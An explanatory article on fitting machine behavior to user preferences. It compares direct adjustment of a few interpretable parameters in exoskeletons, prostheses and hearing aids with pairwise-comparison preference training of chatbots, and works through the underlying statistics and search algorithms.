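# Steering AI behavior through a few interpretable parameters set by human preference

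## Two ways to fit a machine's behavior to a person's preferences

Engineers can fit a machine's behavior to its user in two ways. They can provide a few adjustable numbers that each change something the user can name, such as the timing of a push at the ankle, the treble in a hearing aid or the warmth of a chatbot's replies, and then find the values the user likes best. Or they can collect people's judgments about which of two outputs is better and train the whole behavior on those judgments. Makers of exoskeletons, prostheses and hearing aids have mostly used the first method. Chatbot developers have relied heavily on the second, although some now also offer adjustable traits.

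A person may find a chatbot's answers too soft and want blunter ones. If the assistant has a bluntness slider that runs from 0 to 10, the person can move it from 3 to 7, read a reply or two and perhaps lower it to 6. Without a slider, the person can mark the better reply in each of several pairs, and a training program can then change the model's internal numbers to make replies like the marked ones more likely. The slider works at once, changes one thing and is easy to undo, but it covers only what its designers thought of. If the real problem is that the answers bury their conclusions, making them blunter won't fix it. Training on judgments can, because people can pick the better reply without knowing why they prefer it. For the same reason, it can also pick up things nobody meant to ask for. Someone who keeps choosing the blunter reply may also keep choosing the shorter one, and the choices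 alone don't show which quality the person wanted.

A *policy* is the complete rule by which a system turns its inputs into behavior: in an exoskeleton, the control program that turns sensor readings into motor torque, and in a chatbot, the trained model itself. A *parameter* is one number that changes one nameable aspect of that behavior. A *setting* is one particular combination of parameter values, and the *default* is the setting a user starts from and keeps if they change nothing. (Machine-learning researchers also call the internal numbers of a neural network parameters. A chatbot has billions of them, and their other common name, weights, avoids the confusion.)

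For example, in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) tuned a powered knee prosthesis while people walked on a treadmill. The prosthesis's policy divides each stride into phases and drives the knee differently in each. The team left four parameters adjustable: the point in the stride at which the knee starts to bend, the angle it bends to, and its stiffness while bending and while straightening. They fixed the damping, among other things, to keep the search small.

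A person can find a preferred setting by *direct adjustment*, changing the parameters until satisfied. In *pairwise comparison*, the person tries two settings and says which is better, and an algorithm usually picks the next pair. *End-to-end preference training* also uses pairwise comparisons, but of outputs such as chatbot replies. It adjusts a model's weights so that its behavior as a whole scores better on human judgments, often using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer.

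### From choices to a hidden score

In pairwise comparison, a person chooses which of two settings they prefer. Researchers assume that these choices reflect a hidden score, the setting's *utility* for that person, and estimate it from the choices. Taddei and colleagues avoid asking for ratings out of ten because people's internal scales drift with time and context, whereas people are more consistent when saying that one option feels better than another.

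The usual bridge between score and choice is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / λ))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options. When they are equal, the person picks A half the time. As u(A) rises above u(B), the probability of picking A approaches 1 but never reaches it, because people make mistakes. The parameter λ measures how noisy the judgments are. When λ is small, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher utility, even if the difference is slight, and as λ grows very large, the answers approach coin flips whatever the options. A person picks the better option about 73% of the time when its utility is higher by λ, and about 90% of the time when it is higher by 2.2λ. λ accounts for every source of error, including stumbles, lapses of attention, a faded memory of the first option, and tired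 legs.

The predictions depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to λ. Doubling every utility and λ together changes none of them, so utility has no natural unit. A high utility means only that the person would tend to choose that setting over others, and it does not measure health, hearing or the quality of advice. This form of the rule also holds λ constant, which is doubtful. In one long session of the prosthesis study, the estimate of a participant's favorite setting settled in the first two runs but kept changing in the third. Taddei and colleagues suspect fatigue and suggest letting λ change with time or recent effort.

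Both routes use this rule. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used it to infer which way of walking a person liked. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used it to model choices between chatbot replies.

### How many comparisons a search needs

A method's *sample efficiency* is how few judgments it needs to reach a setting or a model that the user prefers. Information theory sets a minimum. Suppose a machine has four parameters with ten levels each, which makes 10,000 possible settings. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. An answer to "A or B?" provides at most one bit, and only if it is perfectly reliable and both answers were equally likely, so the search needs at least 14 answers.

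Real answers carry less information because people make mistakes. If a person is right with probability p, each answer carries at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is about 0.53 bits at 90% and 0.19 at 75%. The table gives the resulting lower bounds, with a coarser grid of five levels per parameter (625 settings, 9.3 bits) for comparison.

| Share of answers that are right | Most bits per answer | Comparisons for 625 settings | Comparisons for 10,000 settings |
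|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 17 | about 25 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 49 | about 70 |

The bottom row matters because researchers commonly define the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change in a parameter that a person can reliably perceive, as the change that people detect with 75% accuracy. Each comparison between two options that far apart therefore yields about 0.19 bits. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, measured a threshold of this kind for energy use. Ten people in powered ankle exoskeletons walked for two minutes under each pattern of assistance, then signaled with a thumbs up or thumbs down whether it took more exertion than the one before. Most gave about a hundred answers over three or four days. At two minutes per setting, 14 comparisons between successive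 settings would take half an hour, and 70 would take nearly two and a half hours.

A search also gets harder as the candidates improve. Early pairs differ a lot, and people answer them well, but the last few candidates are all good, so the differences in their utilities are small compared with λ. An answer that is right only 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, so it takes more than thirty such answers to provide as much information as one reliable answer.

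These floors assume that each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, which requires some structure in the person's preferences. If preferences for the 10,000 settings were unrelated, each comparison would eliminate only the loser, and finding the winner would take 9,999 comparisons even with perfect answers. But preferences tend to be smooth. Someone who dislikes a very stiff knee will probably dislike one that is nearly as stiff, so a single answer is evidence against many similar settings the person hasn't tried. Search algorithms often build this in with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar settings similar utilities. Preferences may also be correlated across parameters. Tucker and colleagues give the example of users who like both short steps and quick ones. The two parameters then act almost like one, and the search can finish in fewer comparisons than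 the number of settings suggests.

Imperceptible differences lower the number further, because a search need not find the single best setting if the person cannot tell it from its neighbors. If the ten levels of each of the four parameters fall into five pairs that feel alike, every sixteen settings collapse into one, which leaves 625 distinguishable settings and lowers the requirement by four bits. The prosthesis team stopped one of their algorithms once its estimate stayed within 10% of the same point, reasoning that users typically cannot feel smaller differences. The adjustments that hearing-aid clinicians typically make may be too small to perceive. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) recount in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* that earlier tests with brief sentences found consistent preferences only at much larger changes in amplification.

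Taddei and colleagues' first experiment used the 625-setting grid. After five starting pairs, the algorithm needed about 10 more comparisons on average, or 8.5 minutes, to settle. Three people took part, one of whom had lost a leg above the knee, and in 93% of later comparisons they chose the setting the algorithm had found over a random one. If each answer were 90% reliable, singling out one setting in 625 would take 17 comparisons. The search used about 15 and did not single one out, since it ended at a different setting when the same person repeated it. For one participant, both stiffness values were the same in all three runs, but the start of the knee's bend varied between 45%, 50% and 55% of the stride. The method found a region of settings that the person liked better than most of the alternatives, which is probably enough for fitting a device, though three people is a very small sample.

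### Why billions of weights do not take billions of judgments

Training a whole chatbot takes far fewer comparisons per parameter than fitting a few parameters does. If four parameters take a few dozen comparisons, nine billion weights would take tens of billions at the same rate. Asghari and colleagues compared ways of training a language model of about nine billion weights on choices between two replies. The standard method, which gathers all the choices before training, used 200,000 of them. Their own method reached the same performance with fewer than 20,000 by updating the model as choices arrive and picking pairs of replies for which its reward model's predictions are uncertain. Each choice provides at most one bit of information, so 20,000 choices provide at most one bit for every 450,000 weights.

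A larger model trained on real human feedback simulated the human choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, and the same model scored the results. The saving may therefore be smaller with human raters, whose errors need not follow that rule. At half a minute each, 20,000 choices would still take one person about 167 hours, which is a job for a paid workforce. The choices were used to improve general quality across writing, coding, math and many other tasks, so the result doesn't show how many it would take to make one user's assistant blunter.

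Preference training can use far fewer judgments than the model has weights because the weights already encode nearly all the behavior it needs. During pretraining, which comes first, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It can then already produce blunt replies, soft replies, polite refusals and insults. The judgments only have to shift which of these it tends to produce, and each judgment changes a great many weights together. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites research consistent with this explanation, going back to 2020, in which adapting a model often succeeded even when researchers restricted the changes to a small random subset of directions among the weights.

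Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the shift in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest computer program that, given access to a pretrained model, could make it perform a task well. The program might hold a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-weight model's accuracy on grade-school math problems to 72%. The pretrained models they tested scored between 3% and 30% unaided. Reaching the best scores on a test of instruction following required a program of a little over a megabyte. Once a model had been through its maker's later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved it.

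Critics of the view that adaptation is shallow had found that a few training examples do not bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and make their measure depend on the target score, since the last few points of performance may need far more information than the first fifty. Their measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so it does not capture sample efficiency. A half-kilobyte change can still take a great many judgments to discover.

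### Few parameters and interpretable parameters

A few numbers can be enough to change an assistant's behavior without being meaningful controls. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model of about seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on grade-school math by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number scales a fixed random matrix, and the sum of these matrices alters layers throughout the network. Nobody can say what any one of the numbers does, so they would be useless as sliders because a user couldn't predict the effect of moving one.

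The same experiment also shows that setting a few numbers can involve many judgments. The training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it used about 90,000 automatic verdicts of right or wrong to set 208 bits. Morris and colleagues tested only math, and they suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing out longer solutions. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines similarly estimates that a whole math-training run provides about 320,000 bits of information (10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and one bit per verdict). The company's smallest add-on had three million numbers, more than enough to hold that information, and it did as well as retraining all eight billion weights.

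Parameters can also be perfectly interpretable but far too numerous. Choosing a setting for fifty labeled sliders with ten positions each takes about 166 bits of information, which means at least 166 error-free comparisons. Hearing aids are an intermediate case. An audiologist sets how much the device amplifies each band of frequencies, called the band's *gain*. Each gain has a plain meaning, but adjusting every band separately is tedious, so designers put several gains under one control. Yun, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, had listeners set six bands with a single knob. In one version, a turn changed one band at a time. In the other, it changed all six at once, so the knob did not necessarily control a single quality that the user could name. Kursun, Shola and colleagues (2025), in *Variability of self-adjusted gain characteristics*,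 gave older adults a two-dimensional touchscreen for the same six bands.

People can tell the machine more than which option they prefer when its parameters have names they understand. A person who understands a ten-position slider supplies up to 3.3 bits by setting it, while a comparison between two options supplies at most one. Tucker and colleagues chose step length, step width and four other parameters for their exoskeleton partly because users could understand them, and invited wearers to say which parameter to change, in which direction and by how much. In their simulations, this extra feedback helped the search reach good settings sooner. Interpretability can therefore reduce the number of judgments needed, provided that users know what they want from each control.

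### Why exoskeletons and hearing aids

Exoskeletons and hearing aids have a modest number of adjustable parameters, so researchers can search the whole range in a session or two and check the result on the same person. People also differ widely in what suits them. In Tucker and colleagues' study of six able-bodied volunteers, preferred step lengths ran from 8 to 18 centimeters, almost the entire range available. One volunteer's choices fitted a measure that favors keeping the body's weight over the feet, and another's fitted the opposite. *Reducing the energy cost of walking with low assistance levels*, a study of a soft suit that helps the hip to flex, found a similar spread among eight men when an algorithm minimized their energy use without using their preferences. No two men ended with the same pattern of assistance, and the best peak force ranged from 67 to 127 newtons.

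Clinicians usually start fitting a hearing aid with a prescription formula, which computes gain from a person's hearing test. The formula is meant to give what is best for the average person with that test result, according to *Is the outcome of fitting hearing aids to adults affected*, the plan for a systematic review. In *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility* (2018), thirty listeners with mild to moderate hearing loss chose their own amplification. Each was fairly consistent, but they differed widely from one another, and some may prefer settings far from the prescription. With differences this large, a good default still suits many people poorly.

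Engineers also cannot simply compute the right settings for an exoskeleton, because, according to Tucker and colleagues, no measurement has an established link to the user's comfort. Energy use, the usual measure elsewhere in the field, does not help with their machine because it does the walking for its wearer. Engineers therefore have to ask the user. Chatbot designers also have to ask users about qualities such as warmth or bluntness, but the answers are harder to interpret. A stride repeats about every second and feels much the same each time, while bluntness takes a different form in every conversation, so a user's verdict on one reply is weaker evidence about the setting that produced it.

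Each case requires measuring how many judgments the method needs, how much they burden the person, and how much the person benefits from the result. The number of judgments alone can mislead, because thirty comparisons of walking patterns can exhaust someone recovering from a stroke, while the same number of comparisons of short sentences is a light task. Tuning by hand also takes time. Taddei and colleagues cite earlier research in which manually tuning four prosthesis parameters took 46 to 92 minutes.

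A person's preference for a setting does not show that the setting benefits them, so claiming a benefit requires separate evidence. In the hearing study, listeners chose widely different settings, but their choices had little effect on how well they understood speech. In Medrano and colleagues' experiment, the average wearer noticed a change in energy use only when it reached about 23%, while the best exoskeletons of the time reduced energy use by about 14%. A wearer could therefore get the full reduction without noticing it, or give it up for a setting that merely felt better.

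## Wearers who set their own exoskeleton by hand

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) tested how well people can adjust an exoskeleton themselves. They had 24 volunteers, half of whom already knew something about exoskeletons, walk on a treadmill in powered ankle exoskeletons, which help the foot push off. Each volunteer had a touchscreen showing an unlabeled grid and was not told what it controlled. Touching a point on the grid set both how hard the motors pushed at their peak and when in the stride that peak came. According to *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020*, an article on the trade site Exoskeleton Report, the team also rearranged the grid before every trial, so wearers had to find their setting again by feel instead of returning to a remembered spot.

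The preferred peaks ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters of torque, and the preferred timings from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride. When the same person repeated the search, their answers had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-meters and 1.5% of the stride. A range across 24 people usually covers about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation between people was very roughly 2.9 newton-meters and 1.3% of the stride. People therefore differed in torque by more than each person varied between repeats, but in timing by about the same amount. This is good evidence of individual preferences in torque but much weaker evidence in timing, where one good default might have suited most people.

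Each search took an average of 105 seconds, and Newman (2022), in *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, gives the same figure for the newcomers. Learning what was comfortable took longer. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), wearers spent a couple of hours on this, and could then find a comfortable setting on the grid within a couple of minutes. The laboratory developed its next method, which used pairwise comparison, partly to shorten those hours.

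Height and weight, which experts often use to tune exoskeletons and prostheses, did not predict the settings the 24 people chose. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (Clites, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) also found no significant link between body mass and the stiffness that seven people with a below-knee amputation chose for a prosthetic ankle using an unmarked dial. Samples this small can miss a real relationship. A correlation must exceed about 0.4 with 24 people, or about 0.75 with seven, to be significant at the usual level. Still, if body size mattered as much as standard practice assumes, some sign of it should probably have appeared among the 24.

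### Preferences shift with experience

The newcomers chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable group preferred more torque than the newcomers did. Newman describes the knowledgeable group as experienced, but according to Exoskeleton Report, it included people who had heard of exoskeletons but never worn one, so some of the gap may come from confidence or curiosity about the technology. The rise among the newcomers is better evidence for an effect of practice, because the same people changed their preferences. A few hours of walking is too short to show where the rise would level off, but nobody in either group chose the maximum torque, so the newcomers were not all heading for the top of the scale.

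Practice can also mislead wearers who are searching for the setting they prefer. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of an exoskeleton that guides the legs along a fixed path, wearers found the last trial more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait pattern they used. Someone who tries thirty settings in a row may likewise prefer the thirtieth only because they have got used to the machine. Repeating the search with the grid shuffled, as Ingraham and colleagues did, helps to expose this effect, which a single search would not reveal.

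Preferences also depend on the activity. Six of the seven people in the prosthesis study preferred a softer ankle at their normal walking speed than at speeds 30% slower or faster. A setting someone chose once, at one speed on the first day, is best treated as provisional, so making it easy to retune matters more than making the first setting very precise.

### Four timings and a thumbstick

Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, had wearers of a hip exoskeleton adjust four parameters, too many for a two-parameter grid, with a thumbstick. The motors push the thigh backward during one part of the stride and forward during the other, with a fixed peak of 12 newton-meters each way. Wearers controlled four timings: when the push turned backward, when it peaked backward, when it turned forward and when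 it peaked forward. Moving the stick up or down selected a timing, moving it left or right changed it, and a click sent the new pattern to the motors. A monitor displayed the pattern, so these wearers, unlike those with the blank grid, could see what they were changing.

The 11 participants were about 23 years old on average and had never used an exoskeleton. They walked for about five minutes with the starting pattern, practiced making large changes, and then began to tune. The team asked them to try the full range of each timing, to give every setting at least five to ten steps, and to stop once they found the setting they preferred.

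They took 10.9 minutes on average, and the slowest took 16.2. The median participant tried 30.5 settings, though the counts cover only ten people because a technical fault destroyed one person's tuning record. A typical setting lasted 18.7 seconds, or 39 steps. One participant tried 111 settings at about six seconds each and finished in roughly the usual time. With the ankle exoskeleton, wearers had tried an average of 25.6 settings in their first block of trials. Twice as many parameters therefore required only a few more settings, but each setting took three to four times as long. Schäfer and colleagues suggest this is because four timings give a wearer more to compare, and their instructions also required more steps per setting.

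Wearers chose widely different patterns. For one timing, the earliest and latest choices were 22.5% of a stride apart, or about a fifth of a second. People agreed most on when the push should turn forward, and they tended to spend less time on each of its settings. The foot is on the ground at that point, and a badly timed reversal works against the leg, which is probably easier to feel than a peak that comes slightly early. Schäfer and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of this timing or fixing it for everyone, which would leave wearers with three timings to adjust.

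### The time saved

Wearers can tune an exoskeleton themselves with a thumbstick, without a search algorithm, a fixed list of questions or a breathing mask. The usual alternative is an algorithm that minimizes the wearer's energy use, estimated from their breathing. Each setting then takes minutes to assess, because breathing responds slowly to a change in effort and the measurements are noisy.

Ding, Kim and colleagues tuned two parameters in this way in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*. According to Schäfer and colleagues, this took four times as long as setting four parameters with the thumbstick. But the procedure had no rule for stopping early, and its search had in effect settled about halfway through, which reduces the thumbstick's advantage to a factor of two. Another team optimized four hip parameters using an energy estimate based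 on movement and force, which doesn't require waiting for breath measurements. Its full procedure took twice as long as the thumbstick, but its search settled in only slightly more time than the thumbstick took. Much of the time saved with the thumbstick therefore comes from letting people stop when they are satisfied, and an automated search with a good stopping rule could save some of that time too.

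However, people don't always know when they have finished tuning. In *A Biomimetic Gaze Control to Restore Head-Neck Movements* (2026), participants used sliders to tune a robotic neck brace and reported little or no difficulty. One participant tried different settings until the fourth trial, kept roughly the same setting until the twelfth, and then started experimenting again. If the experiment had ended at the tenth trial, that setting would have looked final.

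### What one-at-a-time search misses

The thumbstick allowed wearers to change several timings before clicking, yet in 97.5% of cases they changed only one. This is a sensible way to learn what each control does, but it works badly when the best value of one parameter depends on another. Suppose that a wearer likes the push to turn forward 25 points after its backward peak (a point being 1% of the stride), and cares less about when the whole sequence happens, with a mild preference for the turn to come at 40. An invented discomfort score, where lower is better, might be

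D = (turn − peak − 25)² + 0.1 × (turn − 40)²

At the study's starting values, with the peak at 25 and the turn at 50, D is 10. Moving the turn four points earlier raises D to 19.6 because the gap between them is now wrong. Moving the peak four points in either direction raises it to 26. After these trials, the wearer could reasonably conclude that the starting setting is best. But moving both four points earlier lowers D to 3.6, and moving both ten points earlier lowers it to zero. Changing just one of them by a point or less can also lower D, but wearers can hardly feel changes that small.

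The participants' changes averaged about four points. At that spacing, the ranges the group explored contain well over a thousand combinations, and most people tried about thirty. Their changes did not get smaller over time, although Schäfer and colleagues had expected them to as people closed in on a preference. The experiment did not measure how strongly the timings interact in their effect on comfort, so nobody knows how much the participants missed. The blank grid avoids the problem for two parameters, since one touch changes both. For four parameters, Schäfer and colleagues recommend some guidance from the system, such as suggesting joint changes or requiring a minimum number of settings.

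All participants started with the same four timings, and some explored in only one direction, although they had been told to cover the full range. The table compares the starting values with the average choices.

| Timing (% of stride after the heel lands) | Start | Average choice |
|---|---|---|
| Push turns backward | 95 | 95.3 |
| Backward peak | 25 | 20.0 |
| Push turns forward | 50 | 44.2 |
| Forward peak | 70 | 68.1 |

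People moved the forward turn almost six points earlier than its starting value, toward the values that energy-based optimization had produced in other hip studies (38.7 for Ding and colleagues, 32.6 in another). They stopped short of those values, which could reflect either a pull from the starting point or a real preference for a later turn. Schäfer and colleagues think the bias was small because the final choices varied so much. That argument is weak, since people can end up far apart even if the starting point drew each of them partway back. Only different starting points can settle the question, and the team recommends random ones for future studies. Clites and colleagues had already done something similar, resetting the ankle after each trial to a random stiffness within 25% of the person's last choice. They also urged people to search from "uncomfortably soft" to "uncomfortably stiff"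 before deciding. Their participants repeated the search three times at each speed, whereas Schäfer's tuned only once, so some of the differences between Schäfer's participants may reflect how much each person's choice would vary from one try to the next.

### A flat energy cost around the chosen settings

Walking with the chosen settings took 16.6% less energy on average than walking with the motors off, and every participant saved between 12% and 22%. Schäfer and colleagues estimate the saving at 13.1% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton, once its weight is included, which is a middling result for a hip exoskeleton. Ding and colleagues' optimization reduced the energy used in walking by 17.4%, according to Harvard SEAS's *Personalizing wearable devices*, but the machines differ too much for a close comparison. The thumbstick users were not choosing by preference alone, because the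 team had asked them to find a preferred setting "that reduces walking effort."

The saving shows that the assistance helped, but not that choosing the timings did, because the team did not measure energy use at the starting settings. They did measure it close to each person's choice, moving one timing at a time by 4% or 8% of the stride in each direction and having the person walk for four and a half minutes at each altered setting. None of the four timings made a significant difference. Noise could have hidden a real one, so they also tested whether the data ruled out a change of more than five percentage points in the saving. The data ruled this out for 14 of the 16 altered settings. Five points is nearly a third of the average saving, so the test could still have missed losses that matter to someone walking all day.

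A wearer who sets one timing wrong by 8% of a stride, or about 0.08 seconds, therefore probably wastes little energy. Setting several wrong at once could waste more, but the team did not test that. The result also weakens the case for individual tuning as a way to save energy. The average setting for each timing was within six percentage points of its starting value, so the starting pattern may have served many participants nearly as well.

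Energy use also does not easily explain why people stopped where they did. Near the settings they chose, it varied by far less than the 23% or so that the average wearer in Medrano and colleagues' experiment could notice. People may respond to energy use without being aware of it. Medrano and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which walkers chose the step widths that minimized it. But where energy use barely changes from one setting to the next, there is little to respond to. Schäfer and colleagues assume that their participants also weighed comfort, and suggest that they may have favored settings that tolerate small errors, but did not ask them about either. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* gives some support to the idea that comfort matters. In that study, wearers tried two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton. Some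 preferred the one that made them use more energy, and some said they liked it when every step felt nearly the same.

### Choosing the settings without feeling in control

After tuning, participants walked for one minute with the motors off and one with their own settings, in varying order. They then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton." The ratings measure the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's own actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with the motors off and 0.49 with the chosen settings, and only one person scored higher with the chosen settings. Schäfer and colleagues had expected the score to fall slightly. In an earlier experiment on machine-assisted reaching, it fell by 0.08 when the machine helped correctly and by 0.2 when it helped wrongly.

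The participants had chosen every timing themselves but still felt much less in control once the motors were running. Control over a machine's settings evidently doesn't replace control over what it does from one step to the next, and wearers who feel that the device is moving them may stop using it even if it saves energy. Ingraham told Newman that people won't wear exoskeletons they don't enjoy, however much the machines help. The score might recover with practice, since these were beginners rating a single minute of walking. Because nobody rated assistance they hadn't tuned, the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the timings reduced the loss of perceived control.

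Ingraham's team thinks direct control is most promising outside the laboratory, where wearers could adjust the machine on the spot to terrain and situations that engineers cannot predict. Both exoskeleton experiments used unimpaired adults on treadmills, so the idea remains untested outside the laboratory. Schäfer and colleagues also expect quick tuning to suit older people and people who have trouble walking, but they may find it harder to work a thumbstick while keeping their balance. The prosthesis users managed a dial with a single parameter, and their legs moved most symmetrically at the stiffness they preferred. Clites and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether such preferences are good for people in the long term.

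## Exoskeletons tuned by asking which of two settings feels better

People who tune an exoskeleton by hand mostly change one parameter at a time, and they can stop before reaching a setting they would like better. In pairwise comparison, the wearer only says which of two settings feels better, and an algorithm uses all the answers so far to choose the next setting to try. The wearer needn't know what the parameters are or how they interact. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer*, proposed a method of this kind for prostheses and exoskeletons because engineers have trouble defining a good setting and need to keep the number of experiments small.

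### One round worked by hand

Most of these searches estimate the wearer's utilities with a Gaussian process. Before the first question, the model gives every setting an estimated utility of zero, with wide uncertainty, and assumes that similar settings have similar utilities. A common formula for the correlation between the utilities of settings x and x′ is

correlation = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

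The length scale ℓ determines how much an answer about one setting tells the algorithm about others. With a long ℓ, each answer is evidence about much of the range, while a short ℓ limits it to close neighbors, so the search needs more questions. In simulations, Taddei and colleagues found that an algorithm that estimates ℓ from the answers alone can arrive at an unrealistically large value. Its preference estimates are then nearly the same for every setting and no longer guide the search, so the team recommends building a reasonable range for ℓ into the algorithm beforehand.

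After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the probability of every possible set of utilities. The new probability is proportional to the set's probability before the first question, multiplied by the probability that a person with those utilities would have given all the answers so far. The second factor comes from the Bradley–Terry rule or a similar one. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so researchers usually approximate it with a normal distribution centered on the most probable utilities.

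Suppose the only parameter is step length, with settings of 8, 13 and 18 centimeters. Suppose also that each setting's utility starts with a variance of 1, the utilities of neighboring settings have a correlation of 0.5, and the noise λ is 0.5. The formula then gives the utilities of 8 and 18 centimeters a correlation of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The wearer tries 8 and 13 centimeters and prefers 13.

Let d be the utility of 13 centimeters minus that of 8. Before the answer, d has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The answer favors a large d, while the starting assumptions favor a d near zero. The most probable value balances the two:

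d = (1/λ) × (1 − P(13 preferred to 8)) = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)))

The solution is about 0.52. Each setting's estimate moves by 0.52 times the difference between its correlation with the winner and its correlation with the loser. That difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for 13 centimeters, −0.5 for 8 centimeters, and 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 for 18 centimeters.

| Step length | Estimated utility after the answer | Chance of being the best, before | Chance of being the best, after |
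|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | −0.26 | 37% | 16% |
| 13 cm | 0.26 | 26% | 39% |
| 18 cm | 0.23 | 37% | 45% |

The wearer has never tried 18 centimeters, but its estimated utility rises almost as much as the winner's because it is on the winner's side of the range. 18 centimeters is also now the setting most likely to be the best. The middle setting's utility is strongly correlated with that of both its neighbors, so it less often exceeds both.

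The algorithm chooses what to try next by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one complete set of utilities at random from the model's current distribution and tries the setting with the highest utility in that draw. The chance of trying a setting therefore equals the model's probability that it is the best, which here is 45% for 18 centimeters and 16% for 8 centimeters. If the algorithm always picked the setting with the highest estimate, it would stay at 13 centimeters and never find out about 18.

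The *expected-best-option rule*, which researchers abbreviate to EUBO (expected utility of the best option), scores whole pairs. A pair's score is the average utility of whichever of the two turns out to be better:

EUBO(a, b) = E[max(u(a), u(b))]

In the example, comparing 13 with 18 centimeters scores 0.64, comparing 8 with 18 scores 0.51, and repeating the first comparison scores 0.37. The algorithm therefore selects 13 and 18. If the wearer prefers 13 again, the estimate for 13 rises to 0.51 and the estimates for 8 and 18 both become −0.03. The estimate for 8 recovers a little because the wearer has now preferred the neighboring setting, 13, twice.

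Taddei and colleagues chose the expected-best-option rule over Thompson sampling because they expected it to need fewer questions. In their simulations, it clearly beat choosing pairs at random, but they didn't test Thompson sampling, so the results don't show how much changing the rule helped.

### From one parameter to six on the Atalante

A team led from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) developed three of these methods on the Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorized joints that the company Wandercraft built for people who cannot walk. Computing a stable walking pattern, or gait, takes a long time, so the team prepared a library of gaits in advance for the algorithms to choose from.

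*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method, CoSpar, which uses Thompson sampling. Three able-bodied people each did 20 walks, and CoSpar chose the step length for each walk from 15 values between 8 and 18 centimeters, spaced according to how well users could tell neighboring values apart. After every walk but the first, the wearer said which of the last two they preferred, or that they had no preference. This yields 19 answers from 20 walks, while a new pair for each question would yield only ten. The team did not ask for comparisons with earlier walks because people had difficulty remembering more than two at once.

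Wearers could also suggest a longer or shorter step, by 10% or 20% of the range. CoSpar records each suggestion as another comparison, in which the wearer prefers the suggested step length to the one just tried. Because the wearer has not felt the suggested gait, the method can give this comparison less weight. In simulations with two parameters, suggestions sped up the search in every version the team tried.

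CoSpar had narrowed the search to a fairly small range of step lengths after five walks. After all 20, each person tried three gaits from the top, middle and bottom of the model's estimates, in random order and without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three people ranked them as the model predicted, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by luck. This was an easy test, though, because the gaits included the predicted best and worst. One of the three people repeated the procedure with two pairs of parameters, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and the rankings again matched the predictions.

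CoSpar becomes too slow with more parameters because it keeps an estimate for every setting and a correlation for every pair of settings. Six parameters with ten levels each make a million settings and a trillion entries in the correlation table, all of which the computer would have to update after every walk. According to Tucker and colleagues, the wait was already inconvenient with four parameters, and five or more were impractical.

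Their second method, LineCoSpar, avoids the problem by searching one line at a time. Before each walk, it draws a line in a random direction through the setting with the highest estimate, then considers only the points on that line and the settings the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten points on the line, that is at most 68 settings by the thirtieth walk, however many parameters the machine has. A random line usually runs diagonally, so a step along it changes several parameters at once, which people tuning a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick seldom did.

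The line makes the computation manageable, but the search still needs information from the wearer. Identifying one setting in a million takes about 20 bits, and 29 comparisons that are each right 90% of the time provide at most about 15. To make up the difference, the search can rely on the wearer's suggestions and on the fact that similar settings tend to feel similar. Otherwise it has to settle for a good region. In simulations with six parameters, LineCoSpar was choosing good settings after about 20 walks when it also received suggestions.

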